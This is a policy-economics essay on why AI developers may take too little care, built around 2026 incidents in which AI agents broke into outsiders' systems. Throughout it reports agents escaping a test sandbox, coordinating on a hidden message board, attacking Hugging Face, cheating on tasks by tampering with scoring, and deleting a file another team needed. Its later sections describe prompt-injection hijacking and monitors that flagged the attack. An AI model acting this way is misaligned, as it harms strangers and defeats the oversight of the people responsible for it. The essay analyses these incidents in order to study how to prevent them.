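Limited assets also weaken the incentive to make a disaster smaller. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage with the first release and $5 trillion with the second, but the second is more profitable. Under strict liability the developer would choose the second, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer already facing a ruinous claim might take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

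Smaller firms have this problem even when the potential harm is far from catastrophic. In the running example, a start-up with less than $40 million takes no care under either rule. A large company can put itself in the same position by running a risky project through a small subsidiary, much as oil companies have passed ageing wells to operators that could not afford to plug them.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have even less to lose. Some are large companies, but others earn little from each use of their models. Victims may also be unable to show which model an attacker used, whereas a developer that sells access through its own service can keep logs. Ramakrishnan points out that this can give a developer a reason to release a model's weights, which is the riskier option. Under negligence, a court could at least count that choice against the developer.

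A developer's ability to pay damages can also change quickly. According to *After the AI Crash*, analysts at J.P. Morgan expect $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and think the industry needs $650 billion of revenue a year to justify it. If investors lost confidence, developers would have less money to spend on preventing accidents and fewer assets to lose if one happened.

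### Expected rescue

Owners who expect the government to save their company after a disaster have less to lose. A developer with $120 million would spend $5 million on care under strict liability. If it expected a 50% chance that the government would pay its whole bill, it would behave as if it had $60 million and spend only $2 million on care.

A government rescue weakens the owners' incentive to prevent harm only if they expect it to let them keep some of what they would otherwise lose. If the government compensates the victims but lets the company fail, the owners still lose everything, so their incentive is unchanged.

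A government might want to rescue a developer whose models it depends on. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has a partnership with OpenAI that allows it to install ChatGPT on one of its own computers. This suggests a rescue is possible, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI expects one or takes less care as a result. Ramakrishnan also notes that a company's officers and directors, who make the risky decisions, can generally expect to be much worse off if the company becomes insolvent, even if a bailout is likely.

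Nobody seems to have measured how much the expectation of being rescued affects AI developers. It probably doesn't matter for incidents the size of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could pay for the damage many times over.

### Reasons not to investigate

Making developers pay for harm can discourage them from looking for it. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that tests its products thoroughly creates evidence that plaintiffs can use to show that the product was dangerous and that the company knew it. Proof that it knew can lead a court to add punitive damages. Makers of chemicals and cars have the same incentive to avoid testing, but regulators can order them to test their products and report the results. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable system for AI.

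Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve this. The victim would no longer need to prove that the developer was careless, but would still need to prove that the developer's model caused the harm. If the developer's logs are the only evidence, as they were for the false police tip, a developer that never reads them may never have to pay damages.

Disclosing misuse of its product can also hurt a company. The Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025) argues that the company risks a lower valuation and more attention from regulators, while competitors that say nothing avoid these penalties.

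The disclosures of 2026 count against the strongest version of this argument. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by early August three large developers had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found its cases through a voluntary search. But the damage in these cases was fairly small, and OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity. A developer that suspected its model of causing a billion-dollar loss would have much more to fear from a search. Any developer that chose not to search would also be missing from the record.

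Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of harm than to disclose it. A developer that lost a lawsuit over harm would pay extra damages if it had failed to look for or report that harm, or had not hired independent investigators. Extra damages would not deter a company that is already insolvent, so for catastrophes Ramakrishnan would consider making directors and officers personally liable if the company had not hired such investigators.

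### Making care visible

The US government began asking for incident reports in October 2026. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration's AI task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Such reports help outsiders who would otherwise never learn whose agent harmed them, if the government passes the information on. They do little about incidents the developer has not noticed.

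Employees often see problems first. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board and their forbidden internet access about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. California protects staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but such protection helps only when someone inside the company thinks a problem is serious. It may help more when managers overrule their staff. In a lawsuit over a teenager's death, the family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, over the objections of safety researchers. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Outsiders would struggle to settle such a dispute without evidence from people who were there.

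The government can also inspect models itself. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials can learn something from these tests about how dangerous a model is, but less about how the developer runs its own experiments, where most of the known break-ins began. In August the White House declined to publish the framework it uses for evaluating models, so outsiders cannot see what standard a developer has met.

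Private audits have support from the industry and from both parties. The newsletter X-Risk Daily (2026) reported that OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in May that it backed mandatory third-party safety audits and no longer supported a bill that would have shielded developers from liability. It also reported that Ball and former Biden administration AI adviser Ben Buchanan have called on Congress to require audits of developers' safety claims. Audits fit Ball's argument about catastrophes because they take place before the harm and do not depend on what the developer could pay afterwards.

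The most specific commitments so far come from the White House accord of September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed. On December 3 the companies agreed to dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
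| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The controls address the right problem. They are meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

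Each company will also hire its own auditor, which may make the auditor reluctant to criticise it. Ramakrishnan describes a similar weakness among the organisations that already test AI models. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of these organisations and make up much of their staff, and some of these people probably still own shares in their former employers. The testers also need the developers' permission to examine the models, and could lose access if they write a harsh report.

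Even an honest audit changes a developer's behaviour only if someone can act on it. Under a negligence rule, an audit that showed courts how much care the developer took could lead the developer with $70 million to raise its spending on care from $2 million to the right level of $5 million. An insurer could use the same audit to set a premium. But if victims have no legal claim and customers do not mind, the auditor may only confirm that the developer is spending as little as it finds profitable.

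## The view that developers already have reason to take care

How much care is profitable for a developer depends on how much it would lose from an accident, and sceptics think it already stands to lose a lot. A developer whose agents hack a stranger may lose customers, staff and political goodwill even if it never pays damages. A large enough disaster would also harm its owners. If the sceptics are right, something other than indifference to outsiders must explain the break-ins of 2026.

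### What the Hugging Face attack cost OpenAI

OpenAI spent a good deal of money after its agents attacked Hugging Face. By early August its investigation had used 3 million hours of processor time, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million, according to Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). It also paused parts of its AI training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August. The new safeguards increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

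Only some of this counts as a penalty for harming outsiders. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, so the company would have had to investigate anyway. OpenAI's policy also required a pause because an unreleased model called Astra had reached a certain level of cybersecurity risk. The extra computing is itself spending on precautions.

The outsiders' loss is harder to estimate. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, but that figure was a demand, not a measure of the damage. OpenAI had not agreed to it by late July (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026). He chose not to sue (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026), but a public interest law group did in September (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group wants a court to stop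 OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). Such an order would not compensate Hugging Face.

If Hugging Face lost only a few million dollars, the attack may have cost OpenAI more than it cost the victim. That would support the sceptics, but the largest part of OpenAI's loss, the damage to its reputation, is a guess. Forlini, a reporter, predicted that the company's handling of the attack would affect its share price when it went public. Economists often measure reputational damage by comparing a company's share price with the rest of the market on the day bad news breaks, but OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. Lost contracts or users would also be good evidence, but neither of Forlini's reports gives figures for them.

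Even a large reputational penalty may not make a developer careful enough, because the developer bears it only if the accident becomes public. Suppose that in the running example a public accident costs the developer $300 million in lost business, more than the $200 million that outsiders lose. If only one accident in five becomes public, the average penalty is $60 million, or 30% of the harm, and the developer spends $2 million on care instead of $5 million. If half became public, the average penalty would be 75% of the harm and the developer would spend the full $5 million.

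Customers who object to a developer's conduct also need an alternative. Once Anthropic, Meta and Google had admitted to break-ins of their own, a customer leaving OpenAI would have struggled to find a leading developer with a clean record.

### Existing law

Tort law, which makes people compensate others for wrongs other than breach of contract, already applies to AI developers unless a legislature exempts them. Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) points out that no US law gives software general protection. Software companies have mostly escaped liability because their contracts disclaim it and because code rarely injures anyone directly. Ball expects this protection to weaken, and cites lawsuits over a Snap feature that displayed its users' speed and led to car crashes.

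Ball worries mainly that developers will face too much liability. Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025) blames the spread of strict liability in American courts for soaring insurance premiums and for vaccine makers leaving the market, but concedes that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved. A developer that fears such lawsuits has a reason to be careful even before anyone wins one. The strength of this argument depends heavily on how much of their losses third parties could actually recover.

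Ball concedes that liability is a weak incentive against catastrophes because, insolvency aside, managers tend to put such extreme risks out of mind. For ordinary harm, Ball suggests that developers and business customers could agree by contract who pays, perhaps with terms for compensating bystanders. In return, developers would get protection from tort claims. A reader objected in the comments that the hard case is a bystander who has no contract with anyone. The shop and the developer have little reason to write generous terms for the wholesaler unless a court would otherwise make them pay.

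Another sceptical argument is that AI is not unusual, since cars, chemicals and most other technologies also harm strangers. That is a fair reason not to single AI out. But drivers would probably take less care around pedestrians if no law made them pay for injuries, so the comparison doesn't show that developers are careful enough.

### Sharing in a disaster

A developer's owners and staff have a personal reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them too. Suppose 5,000 of them each value their own life at $10 million, similar to the figures governments use when deciding how much to spend on road safety. Removing a 1% chance of extinction would then be worth $500 million to them together. This strong incentive is a reason to doubt that a well-informed developer would run such a risk for a small gain.

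The 5,000 are still less than a millionth of the world's population, so they have only a tiny share of what is at stake and might refuse a $1 billion precaution that everyone else would gladly have paid for. The argument also doesn't apply to the wholesaler, whose order page can go down without anyone at the developer noticing.

### Developers may not know

Perhaps developers would prevent these incidents if they understood the danger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports this. The leaders handling the July 5 security incident did not realise that agents had built a message board, or what it meant that they were communicating. When OpenAI later reviewed its records, it also found that complex forms of cheating had become more common, and were sometimes rewarded, during a training run that helped produce the model behind the attack.

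OpenAI's failure to protect its own research systems also suggests that ignorance is part of the problem. If it is the whole problem, research, testing and ways of sharing what developers learn would help more than higher damages.

But a developer's ignorance is partly its own choice. What an OpenAI team had noticed in May did not reach the people who needed to know. According to Forlini, the company said it had closely monitored only its riskiest work. Watching more agents and passing on more warnings costs money, and a developer that bears only a small part of the harm has less reason to pay for it. Underinvestment caused by an externality can therefore look like ignorance to outsiders, and even to the developer.

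### Developers may honestly disagree about the risk

Experts who know the same facts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton left Google to warn about AI's dangers, while LeCun and Sutton think such fears are overblown. A developer that shares their optimism might take too little care even if it had to pay for every accident.

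In the running example, suppose a developer bears all the harm but thinks the probability of an accident at each level of care is only 35% of its true value. It expects accidents to cost it $7 million if it takes no care and $3.5 million if it spends $2 million on care, so it spends the $2 million. A developer that knows the true probabilities but bears only 35% of the harm makes the same choice, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart by their spending.

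Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, separate these causes in a mathematical model. One developer sells an AI system to households, and each household's use may harm all the others. With the notation simplified, let *v* be what a customer will pay, *N* the number of households, and *χ* the developer's own exposure to the harm, where 1 means that it suffers as much as one household. The developer expects each customer's use to cost each household *D*, and the regulator expects it to cost *S*. The developer releases the system to everyone if:

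*v ≥ χD*

By the regulator's estimate, society gains from the release only if:

*v ≥ (N + χ)S*

The externality arises because the developer ignores harm to everyone but itself, and so leaves out *N*. The disagreement between the developer and the regulator is the gap between *D* and *S*. The economists assume that developers are never more worried than the regulator.

Neither side knows how harmful the system is. The developer can first release it to a limited number of people, and a larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful it is. The developer then decides whether to sell the system to everyone or withdraw it. Left alone, the developer runs too large a trial or skips the trial, because it ignores most of the harm the trial does and expects favorable results.

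The simplest remedy is to charge the developer for all the harm to others after it occurs, which resembles strict liability. This produces the best outcome, including the right size of trial, if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but it fails if they disagree. Suppose a customer pays $20 and the regulator expects that customer's use to do $50 of harm. A developer that expects only $10 of harm will release the system because it expects the $20 to cover the charge. Multiplying the damages, by any amount, would not stop a developer that was certain there would be no harm.

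An advance charge based on the regulator's own estimate deals with that case, but it works less well for trials. Confident developers expect a trial to lead to large profits, so at any given charge they run bigger trials than cautious ones. The regulator could adjust the charge to each developer's beliefs if it knew them, but developers would pretend to be worried to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour letting the regulator cap the size of the trial and use the results to approve or reject a full release. Every developer in the model wants to sell to at least as many people as the cap allows, so the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. The approach also works when developers have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, which would defeat a charge for harm already done. Guerreiro and colleagues think after-the-fact damages work better where developers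 know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can trace the harm.

The case for approval has two weaknesses. First, the economists measure society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the regulator is right by assumption. If the optimists turn out to be correct, the same policy blocks useful products. Second, approval's advantage over taxes depends on the tax being a flat charge per user. The economists show that a tax that takes all the revenue of a developer that departs from the right plan would work just as well, though such a tax is effectively a cap.

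Their model also addresses release, not care in the laboratory. A rule on trials with customers would not have covered the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

One of the paper's examples supports the view that developers already have reason to take care. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model while it learned about the risks. In the paper's theoretical model, a developer never holds back a release if it suffers none of the harm to outsiders and its customers are happy to buy. So Anthropic presumably expected a bad release to harm the company too, or cared about the harm to outsiders in itself.

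### Rivalry and copying

A developer may hurry to avoid releasing its agent later than its rivals. Suppose two developers each sell an agent like the one in the running example, and both must pay for all the harm they do. Raising spending on care from $2 million to $5 million would save each developer $6 million in expected harm, a net gain of $3 million. But the extra testing takes a month, and a developer that releases a month after its rival loses $5 million of business to it.

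If its rival doesn't wait, a developer that waits loses $2 million. If the rival does wait, the developer gains $3 million by waiting too, but could gain $5 million by releasing first. Each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, although both would be $3 million better off if they both waited than if they both hurried. An agreement or a rule that made both wait would solve the problem in this case, but full liability doesn't.

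Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that the industry needed tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries", as Forlini reported. A developer caught in a race would want such tools, but so might one that had just slowed down and wanted its rivals to do the same. OpenAI's decision to pause some training on its own suggests that rivalry leaves some room for caution, although the pause lasted only two weeks and work on its products continued.

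Developers also have less reason to fund safety improvements that others can copy. Suppose a project to improve monitoring would cost $10 million and save each of five developers $4 million. It would save the industry $20 million, but no single developer would pay for it if the others could use the results free. Economists call such knowledge a public good. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack helped others in this way by prompting Anthropic to search its own records.

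This explanation fits research better than routine precautions. A rival can copy a monitoring method, but it gains little when OpenAI has someone read OpenAI's alerts. The explanation also suggests a different remedy, such as public funding or a shared laboratory. Higher damages would give each developer more reason to want the research done, but each would still be tempted to let someone else pay for it.

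### Benefits that developers do not capture

Innovators usually capture only part of the value they create. A firm that sells an agent for finding flaws in software cannot charge everyone whose computer becomes safer. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes such a firm pay for all the harm it does while others enjoy many of the benefits for free, so it may release too few useful products. For example, fear of lawsuits probably drove some useful vaccines off the market.

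In the running example, even with the best level of care, the agent costs society $1 million more than it is worth to its developer and customers. Suppose it also brings $3 million of benefits to people who pay nothing. Society would gain $2 million from its release, but a strictly liable developer would lose at least $1 million and so would keep it off the market. Under a negligence rule, the developer would spend $5 million on care, owe nothing for the remaining accidents and release the agent.

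Steven Shavell and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil reply that the government should subsidise the benefits and still charge for the harm. A $3 million subsidy would lead the strictly liable developer to release the agent. The developer would still spend $5 million on care, because the subsidy doesn't depend on how careful it is and each accident costs it money. Under a negligence rule, the developer would release the agent even if the free benefits were worth nothing.

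Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a scheme, given how many uses these models have. A general subsidy would also leave many smaller decisions distorted. For example, if a user asks for code that has both honest and criminal uses, a strictly liable developer has an incentive to make its model refuse, however large a grant the company receives. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of request would offset that incentive, and legislators are unlikely to write thousands of such subsidies.

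This objection is strong when the risky behaviour is itself useful to other people. It is weaker when an agent knocks a wholesaler's order page offline, since hardly anyone benefits from that. Isolating a test properly also deprives the public of little beyond some delay. Both sides would make developers pay for harm caused by carelessness, but they disagree about whether developers should also pay for accidents that happen despite proper care.

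### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Why care is too low | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders is unpriced | Developers guard themselves and their customers better than strangers, even against dangers they understand equally well |
| Limited assets | Care falls short mainly where the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns |
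| Ignorance | Developers fail to protect themselves too, and improve once they learn of a danger, even if the penalties stay the same |
| Honest disagreement | Developers that know the facts still expect few accidents, and don't much mind promising to pay for them |
| Rivalry | Developers cut precautions that take time, especially when a competitor is close, and welcome rules that bind everyone |
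| Copying | Developers neglect research that rivals could use, but not the protection of their own systems |

The Hugging Face attack fits more than one row of the table. OpenAI reported that the attack did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked, while an outsider had to rebuild its own servers. We would expect this if developers protect customers first. But research systems and commercial products may be separate for ordinary engineering reasons, and the damage to OpenAI's own research systems suggests ignorance.

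OpenAI's former support for the Illinois liability shield is a little more revealing, because a company that expects to do no harm has less reason to want one. Such a company might still want a shield, though, since lawsuits are expensive even for defendants who win them.

The firms' responses to the attack are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and Anthropic searched its logs, as firms would if they had just learned of a danger. But the publicity had also made another incident more damaging to them, so a firm that cared only about its own losses would have done the same.

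A better test would compare how often a developer's agents damage their users' files with how often they interfere with strangers' systems, once the developer has known about both problems for some time. The delay matters because customers complain about a deleted file within hours, but the developer may never hear about interference with a stranger's system.

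## How much care agent developers take

All of these explanations assume that developers take too little care, which is harder to establish than the incidents of 2026 might suggest. To show it, one would have to identify a precaution that a developer could have taken at the time but didn't, and that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In the running example, raising spending on care from $2 million to $5 million prevents more expected harm than it costs, but raising it further to $8 million does not. A developer is therefore underinvesting if it stops at $2 million, but not if it stops at $5 million.

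Spending totals can't show whether developers take enough care, because the right amount depends on how much harm the spending prevents. Spending $2 million would be too much if the agent could do only $20 million of damage and the precautions prevented just $1 million of expected harm. Totals also don't show what the money bought. A developer could count heavy spending on keeping its chatbot polite as safety spending and still have nobody watching its agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that work on responsible AI is not keeping pace with deployment. That is worrying, although care doesn't have to grow as fast as use, since one good safeguard can cover many more users at little extra cost.

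### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents, using public information as of December 31, 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that are available to anyone, work with little supervision, and either have many users or come from a major developer. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, five are browser agents and thirteen are platforms for automating office work. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behave. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but gave substantive comments on only four agents.

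| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No public information about testing by third parties | 23 |
| A system card (a developer's report on its tests) for the agent itself, not just the underlying model | 4 |
| Documented isolation in a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Published identifiers that let a website recognise the agent | 7 |
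| Web traffic that imitates a person's browser | 6 |
| No documented practice of telling people they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |

The last row is the closest figure to a count of complaint routes for outsiders, but it is only a rough match. These programmes serve researchers who have found a flaw in the product, not outsiders like the wholesaler, which knows only that its order page is down.

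A firm can take care without disclosing it. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had a security firm try to break into its agent product but published neither the method nor the results. Disclosure can also make a firm look more careful than it is. Claude Code, from Anthropic, was the only product with public information in all eight of the index's safety fields, and OpenAI also reported more than most. But both companies' agents broke into strangers' systems during internal tests, which the index does not cover because it includes only products on sale.

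A website can identify an agent only if the developer has published what to look for. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site check where each one came from. If the furniture shop's agent had done this, the wholesaler could have known whose agent had opened its price list. Signing would help less when agents route their attacks through other people's machines, as they did in July.

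Signing appears to take little technical work, since OpenAI already does it in a popular product. Lost business may be a bigger obstacle, because a site that can recognise an agent can also block it. Amazon threatened Perplexity, an AI search company, with legal action because its Comet browser agent did not identify itself. But when a site blocks an agent, part of the developer's loss is the site owner's gain, so signing could be worthwhile for society even where it is bad for the developer's business. Of the practices in the index, signing is probably the best candidate for underinvestment, although nobody has measured how much harm it would prevent.

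### Cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers agents' behaviour as well as paperwork, on December 1, 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes this benchmark, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

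| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be explained that way. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

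OpenAI sells a model that cheats in fewer than 1% of runs, which suggests that a developer whose model cheats in half of them could have done better. Comparisons within a single company also suggest that developers can reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Claude Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, cheats much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Low rates don't seem to follow automatically from greater capability. CyberScoop reports that the UK AI Security Institute found no relationship between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat, and that researchers there suspect that training techniques are responsible.

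The spread still doesn't show the drawbacks of those techniques, which might require a developer to pay for a great deal of extra training or accept an agent that gives up on more tasks. The better methods may also not have existed when the older models went on sale.

Some of the spread may come from the choice of tasks and models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the UK institute's capability tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in the institute's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, three OpenAI models cheated between 11.4% and 14.1% of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus did so 9.1% of the time. That range is much narrower than Gray Swan's, but these models come from the two developers that lead Gray Swan's ranking.

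Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. With a list of banned behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. A paragraph of instructions costs almost nothing, so this is the best evidence that developers can take some care at little cost.

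The stricter instructions may help outsiders less than the fall in cheating suggests, because the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the computers that ran the test. Copying a published solution mainly misleads whoever set the task, whereas probing machines is closer to breaking into someone's server.

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A low rate of cheating by an agent working alone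 may therefore be a poor guide to what hundreds of agents will do when they share a message board. Keeping agents from reading one another's messages might protect outsiders as much as better training would.

The tracker is fairly good evidence that some developers could have reduced cheating, but much weaker evidence that doing so would have been worthwhile. It is also poorly suited to testing the externality explanation, because much of this cheating harms customers, who have reason to complain if they pay for working software and get a rigged test result.

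### Tests for harm to users and to strangers

If developers neglect harm to outsiders because they don't have to pay for it, we would expect them to test more thoroughly for dangers to their users. One such danger is prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or email hijacks an agent that can reach the user's money and files. The matching danger to outsiders is unauthorised access, in which an agent enters a system without the owner's permission.

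The system card for ChatGPT Agent conflicts with a simple version of this prediction. Staufer and colleagues report that OpenAI tested for false statements and unfairness, but also for hacking ability, autonomy and help with weapons. Most victims of a biological weapon would be people who have no dealings with OpenAI. Developers evidently do pay for some tests that protect outsiders, at least where the possible harm is enormous and governments are watching.

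These tests mostly measure what a malicious user could get from the model, or how capable it is. A test of hacking ability shows whether an agent can break into a wholesaler's server, but not whether it will do so when a shopkeeper asks it to find cheaper chairs. After its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI created a test of how readily they compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

The safeguards in products give mixed evidence on whether developers protect users better than outsiders. Of the 30 agents in the index, seven have documented defences against prompt injection, which protect users, and seven publish identifiers for websites, which help outsiders. The six agents that imitate human traffic are stronger evidence that developers take less care over outsiders. The developer of one product, Browser Use, advertises that it can get past the systems websites use to block bots,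 whereas a developer would be unlikely to advertise a weakness that exposed its users, such as being easy to hijack.

Perplexity has published research on preventing prompt injection, but Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, reported that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to get around sites' blocks. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user is doing what a human assistant would do, and should not have to follow rules written for crawlers. This is a reasonable defense of reading public pages, but it only weakly supports hiding who is reading them. Perplexity's users were not especially safe either, since researchers found several ways to hijack its Comet browser in 2025.

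Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection in Gray Swan's results, Faisal reports, although they cheated more often than the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that put users first might produce that pattern, but cheating also harms users, so the pattern fits that explanation only loosely. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so researchers could try separating the scenarios that harm the user from those that harm someone else, such as the team that lost its file. That would come close to comparing damage to users' files with interference in strangers' systems.

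The clearest difference is within OpenAI, between its customers' agents and the agents in the tests that led to the July attack. Customers' agents ran with protective instructions, classifiers that look for unsafe behaviour, and software that reviews an agent's actions. OpenAI did not use these in the tests. When it later ran the review software on records of the attack, the software flagged many of the dangerous actions.

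OpenAI wanted to measure the models without restraint, which justifies leaving out instructions and blocks that would have changed the result. It is a weaker reason for leaving out a reviewer that could have alerted staff without interfering with the agent. The externality explanation predicts the reviewer's absence, though OpenAI's own systems also went without that protection.

### Budgets and grades

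Company statements about safety spending can be vague. OpenAI says that its repairs came "at significant cost" and that it is putting significantly more computing into monitoring, but gives no dollar figure for either. Adding up the figures in Forlini's reports would not give a safety budget, because they combine the cost of a precaution (extra computing for training) with a cost of the accident (the investigation).

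Even if a developer published the size of its safety staff and the share of its computing used for safety, readers would still have to decide what counts as safety work. Training an agent to stop when a task is impossible, for example, protects third parties but also improves the product. The developer has an incentive to define safety work broadly. Outsiders who estimate from job titles or research papers will miss engineers who do safety work as part of another job. Company filings may not resolve this either, because US accounting rules require companies to report their research and development spending but not how much of it goes to safety.

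The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four received a lower grade this time and only Meta received a higher one.

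These grades do not measure spending. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, where Anthropic earned a B+, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more about what it already does. The ranking roughly agrees with Gray Swan's, with OpenAI and Anthropic near the top of both and xAI near the bottom, which suggests that the grades partly reflect behaviour. But a single grade hides differences between a company's models. Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8% on the cheating test.

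Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments. Companies under pressure from rivals might well abandon precautions that were worth keeping, but they might also drop promises that had turned out to do little good. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much good each promise did and how much it burdened the company.

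### The Hugging Face case

OpenAI's use of monitoring before the July attack is the best case for testing whether developers underinvest. OpenAI already monitored its coding agents and many of its training runs, so it could have monitored these tests too, but it did not. Given what staff had noticed in May, the danger was not remote. The remaining question is whether monitoring the tests would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

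Suppose that, given what OpenAI knew by the end of June, monitoring the tests would have cut the chance of a serious break-in from 10% to 2%. The monitoring would then have been worth up to $400,000 to outsiders if they stood to lose $5 million, and up to $8 million if they stood to lose $100 million, the value of the computing that Hugging Face's chief executive later asked for. These probabilities are invented. Nobody has published the real probabilities, the outsiders' losses or the cost of the monitoring, which includes computing and staff time spent on false alarms.

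The case for the other precautions is less clear. Stronger isolation might have kept the agents in, but OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents escaped through flaws that were unknown at the time. OpenAI could have paused the tests after the warnings of June 27 or July 4, but it has not published the figures needed to judge whether pausing would have been worthwhile.

Since the attack, OpenAI has required monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It evidently thinks monitoring is worth paying for now, but it knows more about the danger than it did in June and has more to lose from a second incident. Even so, monitoring is probably the precaution it should have taken earlier.

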